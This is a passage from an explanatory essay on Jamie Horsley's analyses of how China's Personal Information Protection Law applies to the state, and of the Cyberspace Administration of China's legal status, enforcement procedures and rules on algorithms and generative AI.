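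Horsley called the draft law's application to the state "largely aspirational" because the state would keep wide powers to use data and people who sued agencies seldom won. She still thought the draft worthwhile because it would strengthen duties that already bound officials under the Civil Code and other laws, and because even unsuccessful lawsuits could lead to improvements. She ended by asking the legislature to give citizens explicit legal tools to enforce their privacy rights against the state.

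### The law and the cases since

The legislature adopted the PIPL in August 2021, and it took effect that November. The law gave Horsley part of what she wanted. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown, explains in *Authoritarian Privacy* (2024) that Article 50 lets people sue a data handler that refuses a request to exercise their rights. Since Article 33 applies the law to state organs, a person should in principle be able to sue an agency that refuses to correct a record. But the law has no special procedure for suing the state, and under Article 68, superiors still deal with state organs that break the rules.

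The final law is weaker than the draft in one respect, because it dropped the ban on state organs passing personal information to each other without consent or legal authority. The new Article 36 instead requires them to store personal information in mainland China. Xinhua's *China's State Council outlines legislative priorities for 2025* (2025) announced government plans for regulations on data sharing. These took effect in August 2025 and gave the practice a firmer legal basis.

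Few people seem to have used the PIPL against the government in court. In August 2023 Jia searched the national database of court decisions for the law and found 165 entries, of which 83 were criminal, 50 were civil and only one was administrative. The database is incomplete, and he warns that the sample is unrepresentative, but the imbalance is what one would expect from Horsley's analysis.

Prosecutors have been more active. They filed 147 public interest cases on personal information in 2019 and 5,188 in the first nine months of 2022, although many of these concerned companies. When they act against a government body, they usually start by formally suggesting that it correct the problem. Before the PIPL, a county agricultural bureau in Jiangxi put the ID numbers and bank details of more than a thousand farmers online, and took them down after prosecutors intervened. Jia finds that state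 organs typically get into trouble for careless publication like this, not for surveillance. This route may become more important, because Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) includes a law on public interest litigation by prosecutors.

Critics had expected the law not to restrict state surveillance. World Politics Review's *China's New Data Protection Law Won't Rein in State Surveillance* made that argument in its headline a week after the first draft appeared. When the law passed, Article 19's *What does China's new data protection law mean for users' privacy?* welcomed the limits on companies but called the exceptions for the state vague and far too broad. Public cameras can use facial recognition to protect "public security", and a sign announcing them is of little use to people who cannot avoid them. The organisation also thought the law would do nothing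 to stop the forced collection of biometric data from Uyghurs.

Horsley does not really dispute this. She claimed only that the draft set legal checks on the state's "ordinary operations", which recalls her distinction between the "normal" and "exceptional" legal systems. But officials can use an ordinary system for exceptional purposes. In 2022, officials in Zhengzhou gave 1,317 people red COVID health codes, which restricted their movement, to keep them from protesting over frozen bank deposits. The check came from higher authorities, who punished officials after the codes had already been used this way.

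### Why an authoritarian state protects privacy

Jia rejects the idea that China passed privacy laws mainly to help its digital economy. China's online retail market had already overtaken America's in 2013, before most of those laws existed. He thinks national security and global influence are also only partial explanations. The PIPL was not simply a way to attack technology companies either, since the draft came out before the October 2020 speech by Ant's founder, Jack Ma, that preceded the government's crackdown on them.

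Jia himself argues that China adopted privacy law to help maintain the surveillance state. His explanation starts with public anger over stolen data, intrusive apps and facial recognition. By passing and enforcing privacy laws, China's leaders can present themselves as protecting people from criminals, greedy companies and careless local officials, without counting the central government among the offenders. Jia argues that this makes the leadership look responsive and may soften criticism of its own surveillance.

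Much of his evidence comes from speeches, state media and cases that officials chose to publicise. In Xi's 2022 report to the Party congress, for example, personal information appears beside food and drug safety, not in the passages on trade or the digital economy. Such sources are good evidence of how the leadership wants people to see the law, but they cannot show whether people are persuaded.

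Horsley also thinks the Party protects privacy partly to keep its legitimacy, but she gives the public a larger role. In the Carter Center interview, she recalled that when the zero-COVID policy ended, some local governments wanted to keep the health codes but dropped the idea because residents objected. Jia agrees that ordinary people can influence policy in limited ways, but he is less hopeful about the security services. If the law helps make their surveillance acceptable, the leadership has little reason to let citizens use it against them.

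## Her study of the agency that regulates data and algorithms

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) controls what may appear online, oversees the protection of personal data, and writes many of the rules on algorithms. Horsley examined its legal status in *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (DigiChina, 2022). She found that the CAC often behaves like a government agency but belongs to the Communist Party, so it is unclear whether anyone can hold it to the laws that bind government agencies.

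### The DiDi case

Horsley opened with the ride-hailing company DiDi, which raised $4.4 billion in a share sale in New York at the end of June 2021. Two days later the CAC began its first cybersecurity review, citing unspecified risks to data and national security, and stopped DiDi from registering new users. It then ordered Chinese app stores to remove DiDi's apps for illegally collecting personal information.

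The legal basis for the review was doubtful. DiDi did not need Chinese approval to sell shares in the United States. The review rules at the time covered the purchase or installation of products and services that might endanger cybersecurity, and a share sale did not appear to involve either. On 10 July, eight days after the review began, the CAC published a draft revision that would require certain companies with data on more than a million people to pass a review before listing abroad. It issued the draft alone, though it had written the original rules with other regulators.

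Those original rules allowed 45 days for an ordinary review and up to three and a half months for a contested one. DiDi's review took more than a year. By the time the CAC fined the company $1.2 billion in July 2022, its market value had halved since the listing. An unnamed official told journalists about many violations of the cybersecurity, data security and privacy laws, but did not explain what had prompted the review. The CAC withheld the full decision on national security grounds, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fine was based on the privacy law, the PIPL, which took effect only after the review began.

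Horsley suspected that politics mattered more than data security. DiDi may have angered the CAC by going ahead with the sale after the regulator asked it to wait. She also noted that the CAC was following a recent Party policy of closer scrutiny of data leaving the country. It acted on that policy before it proposed the rule.

### From propaganda office to Party institution

The CAC began in May 2011 as the State Internet Information Office, a small unit inside the State Council Information Office, which was the government name of the Party's External Propaganda Office. The unit's first director ran both parent offices and was a deputy head of the Party's Central Propaganda Department. The unit was responsible for coordinating the agencies that policed websites, managing online news and government propaganda, and punishing violations.

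In 2014 the Party set up a leading group on cybersecurity under Xi Jinping and merged the internet office with the group's own office. That August the State Council authorised the reorganised body to manage online content and enforce the rules on it. The body kept its Chinese name but took a new English one, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The 2016 Cybersecurity Law tasked it with coordinating cybersecurity work across agencies, and two 2021 laws extended its role to data security and personal information.

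A reorganisation in March 2018 turned the leading group into a permanent Party commission, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, with the CAC as its office. The State Council then published a list of its institutions, marking each with a bullet point except the CAC. A note beside the CAC's name said that it was "a single institution with two nameplates" and belonged among the bodies directly under the Party's Central Committee. Horsley concluded that the CAC was apparently not an administrative agency, even when it used powers that the legislature had given it. The wording of the laws supports her, since they mention the CAC and "State Council departments" separately. If the CAC were one of those departments, the laws would probably say "other State Council departments".

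Some evidence supports the opposite view. The CAC uses its state name when it fines companies and meets foreign regulators, and the State Council formally appoints its leaders, though only after the Party has announced their Party posts. The CAC's website alternates between a banner with the State Council's logo and one with the hammer and sickle. Horsley thought the legal question depended on whether the state side acts independently of the Party side. Outsiders can hardly judge that, because the commission is so secretive that she could not find a report of a single meeting. Yet the review rules give the commission the final say on cybersecurity reviews.

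### Judging the CAC as an ordinary agency

Horsley compared the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) with the standards Chinese law sets for agencies and found that the CAC did best on rulemaking. It usually publishes drafts for 30 days, sometimes less, and collects comments through the Ministry of Justice's website, as other regulators do. But it has no published rulemaking procedures of its own and no annual agenda.

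The legal status of the CAC's rules is also uncertain. The agency calls many of them departmental rules, but the PIPL refers to "laws, administrative regulations, and CAC provisions", whereas the usual phrase ends with departmental rules. Horsley wondered whether the CAC's provisions might become a new category of legislation, as the supervision commission's regulations had, or might count as policy documents or internal Party regulations. Their classification affects whether they legally bind companies.

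The CAC publishes the requirements for online news licences and press cards, and some lists of licensed organisations. Unlike most regulators, it had no rules explaining how an applicant could comment on a licensing decision, appeal against it or sue.

The CAC's rules on punishment were better but narrow. Procedures from 2017 let people contest a penalty, ask for a hearing, and then appeal or sue. But the procedures dealt with online content, and Horsley doubted that they authorised action in other fields. The CAC had not updated them since the legislature overhauled the Administrative Punishment Law in 2021. That law requires agencies to publish punishments that have a certain social impact, as the DiDi fine surely did. When the CAC apparently finished reviewing two other companies, it announced nothing, and the companies themselves reported that they had corrected unspecified problems.

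Disclosure was one of the weakest areas for the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC does not publish its budget, its internal structure or the document that defines its duties. It files no annual report under the open government information regulations and offers no channel for requesting records, even though one of its deputy directors sat on the national leadership group for open government.

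Its Party status does not fully explain this. The Supreme People's Court held in 2018 that Party organisations' information is generally outside the OGI regulations. But after that year's reorganisation, the State Council instructed the Propaganda Department that merged bodies should in principle count as administrative organs when they independently carry out legal duties in their own names. Some merged bodies, including the state secrets administration, file annual OGI reports, and so does at least one local cyberspace office. The cyberspace office in Yinchuan, in northwestern China, publishes a table of the penalties it can impose, with the legal basis and the steps its staff must follow. Under the first entry, news services that carry banned content can be fined 20,000 to 30,000 yuan in serious cases.

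Someone with a grievance against the CAC had few clear options. Its website let people report breaches of Party discipline and write to the director's mailbox. A company that disagreed with the result of a security assessment for sending data abroad could only ask for a reassessment, whose result was final.

Horsley found no lawsuit against the central CAC and only a few against local offices. In 2019 a court in Harbin ruled that the city's cyberspace office was not an administrative organ and that people could not sue it. In a 2020 case about an information request, the Shanghai office answered the request and apparently did not dispute that it was a proper defendant. The court dismissed the case because the information was exempt from disclosure.

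The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the Harbin court decided the question of status and the Shanghai office seems never to have raised it. The Harbin court could also have ruled differently, since the Administrative Litigation Law lets people sue over the acts of organisations authorised by a law or regulation, as well as those of government agencies. Another court could treat a cyberspace office as such an organisation, but it would need the confidence to allow a suit against a body that answers to a commission under Xi.

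### Six missing protections

In September 2022 the CAC published draft enforcement procedures that would replace the 2017 ones and extend their coverage to cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Horsley translated the draft for DigiChina as *Provisions on Procedures for Administrative Law Enforcement by Cyberspace Departments* (2022) and analysed it in a separate DigiChina article that November.

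The draft gave people more protection than the old procedures. A company facing a large fine or closure could request a hearing within five working days. Officials had to explain a proposed penalty and consider the company's reply, and could not punish a company more heavily for defending itself. They could not rely on illegally obtained evidence or fine anyone twice for the same violation. They normally had 90 days to decide a case.

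Most of the new language came from the Administrative Punishment Law, but Horsley thought the CAC had chosen carefully what to copy. She listed six requirements it had left out, including the rule in Article 64 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) that nobody who investigated a case should chair the hearing.

The CAC adopted the final procedures in March 2023, and they took effect that June. *China’s CAC Promulgates Administrative Law Enforcement Procedures* (2023), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, goes through the main articles and mentions none of the six protections. This suggests that they are still missing, though a summary can leave things out. According to China Justice Observer's *China Issues Procedural Rules for Cyber Law Enforcement* (2023), the final version does keep the rights to seek administrative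 reconsideration and to sue.

| Protection Horsley found missing | The 2022 draft | Reported content of the 2023 procedures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigators do not chair hearings, and those who decide fines do not collect them | Officials with a personal interest must step aside, but no rule on either point | A right to a hearing; no rule on who chairs it |
| A time limit on punishment, normally two years and in some serious cases five | No stated period, but officials may open a case only within "the statutory time period" | Deadlines for deciding a case; no limit on opening an old one |
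| Publication of who can punish, on what grounds, by what procedure and with what remedies | No such duty | No such duty |
| A right to refuse an inspection if officers do not show valid credentials | Officers must show credentials; no right to refuse | The same |
| Publication of decisions that have a certain social impact | No such duty | No such duty |
| Compensation for harm caused by enforcement | No such right | No such right |

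Horsley's criticism about time limits seems too strong. Article 18 of the draft, in her own translation, let officials open a case only within the statutory period, presumably the one in the Administrative Punishment Law. Her criticism of the other gaps is harder to dispute.

The final version was stricter than the draft in at least one respect. Under the draft, the leaders of a cyberspace office could keep extending their own deadline in a particularly complicated case. WilmerHale reports that under the final version, the office above it must decide on any further extension.

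These omissions would matter less for an ordinary ministry, because the Administrative Punishment Law would apply anyway and a ministry's own rules cannot override it. Horsley worried that the parts of the law the CAC and its local offices do not adopt may not bind them, because they answer to the Party and are not administrative organs. The CAC might disagree, since it cited the law as a basis for the draft. But it has not made its position clear, and its refusal to publish the DiDi decision gives little reason to assume it considers itself bound by the whole law.

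China's industry ministry, an ordinary State Council agency, introduced its own penalty procedures three months after the CAC did. Jihong Chen, a lawyer at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, writes in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* that the ministry's procedures emphasise transparency and protection for the people under inspection.

### How the CAC became so powerful

Horsley returned to the CAC in a chapter she wrote with Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Leiden University. It is the first chapter of *The Emergence of China's Smart State* (2024), which Creemers edited with Papagianneas and Knight. Reviewing the book in The China Quarterly, Jian Zhang of King's College London calls the chapter the first in-depth academic analysis of the CAC that he knows of.

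Earlier research had found that China's new regulators tended to lack authority. According to Zhang's review, Horsley and Creemers show that the CAC avoided this problem because the central party-state gave it resources, while the growth of online content and the need to protect users' data gave it opportunities to expand. They describe the CAC as still changing and having to balance national security against economic growth. Zhang doubts that the agency has overtaken the Central Propaganda Department or the NDRC, the planning agency, in practice.

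Creemers described some limits on the CAC's power in an interview with Kuo (2023), *In a League of Its Own*. The agency has a direct line to the top leadership and oversees an investment fund that takes small but influential stakes, known as "golden shares", in large internet companies. Yet it spent years fighting the Ministry of Public Security over data protection, and few regulations passed in that time. It had to revise its rules on sending data abroad because they were too burdensome for business. Local offices do most of the enforcement, and their competence varies widely.

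The CAC faces resistance mainly from other parts of the state and from officials worried about the economy. A large industry may be able to benefit from this resistance, but an individual user or a small company has no way to invoke it.

### The rules on algorithms

The CAC's best-known rules on algorithms are the algorithm recommendation provisions, which it issued with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. They have applied since March 2022 to online services that use algorithms to recommend, rank, filter or generate content, or to assign work to people such as delivery drivers.

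Companies must tell users that they use such algorithms and let them switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics. They may not use people's habits to charge them unreasonably different prices, and platforms that assign work must protect workers' pay and rest. Companies must also promote "mainstream" values, a requirement that reflects the CAC's origins in propaganda. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise large numbers of people must file details of their algorithms within ten working days of launch. The CAC runs the registry and publishes a short description of each algorithm, but not the company's self-assessment.

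Horsley does not appear to have written an article about these provisions. DigiChina published comments on the draft by three experts in August 2021, and she was not among them. Her work on the CAC is relevant because the agency leads enforcement of the provisions. Her doubts about appeals and lawsuits apply if it rejects a company's filing or fines it. The procedure is officially a filing and not a licence, so it is also unclear whether the company could rely on the Administrative Licensing Law.

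How easily a platform can challenge a decision in court may depend on which of the four bodies made it. The three bodies other than the CAC are ordinary State Council agencies, which people can normally sue. A platform that the market regulator fines for unfair pricing therefore has a clearer route to court than one that the CAC punishes for its content recommendations, even though both penalties may come from the same rules.

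Creemers has pointed out that the provisions do not cover the government's own use of algorithms. If officials built the opaque citizen score that Horsley warned about in 2018, they would not have to register it or let people opt out. Article 24 of the PIPL offers some protection, since it lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects their rights and refuse one made solely by a machine. Horsley had noted the draft law's rules on automated decisions when she examined how it would apply to state organs. But the Article 24 rights are less useful against an agency than against a company, because the law makes exceptions for official duties and the state is difficult to sue.

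The CAC's role in AI has since grown. In 2023 it issued interim measures on generative AI with six other central bodies. Services offered to the public that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered. According to Lingua Sinica's *Laying Down the Law*, the CAC planned stronger oversight of AI-generated content, recommendation algorithms and automated decision-making in its first annual report on the rule of law online.

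The legislature has also amended the Cybersecurity Law, a revision the CAC had only proposed when Horsley discussed it in November 2022. The amended law, in force since January 2026, raises some penalties and adds an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and monitoring risks more closely. It does not name the agency responsible for this supervision or create a way for the public to challenge it.
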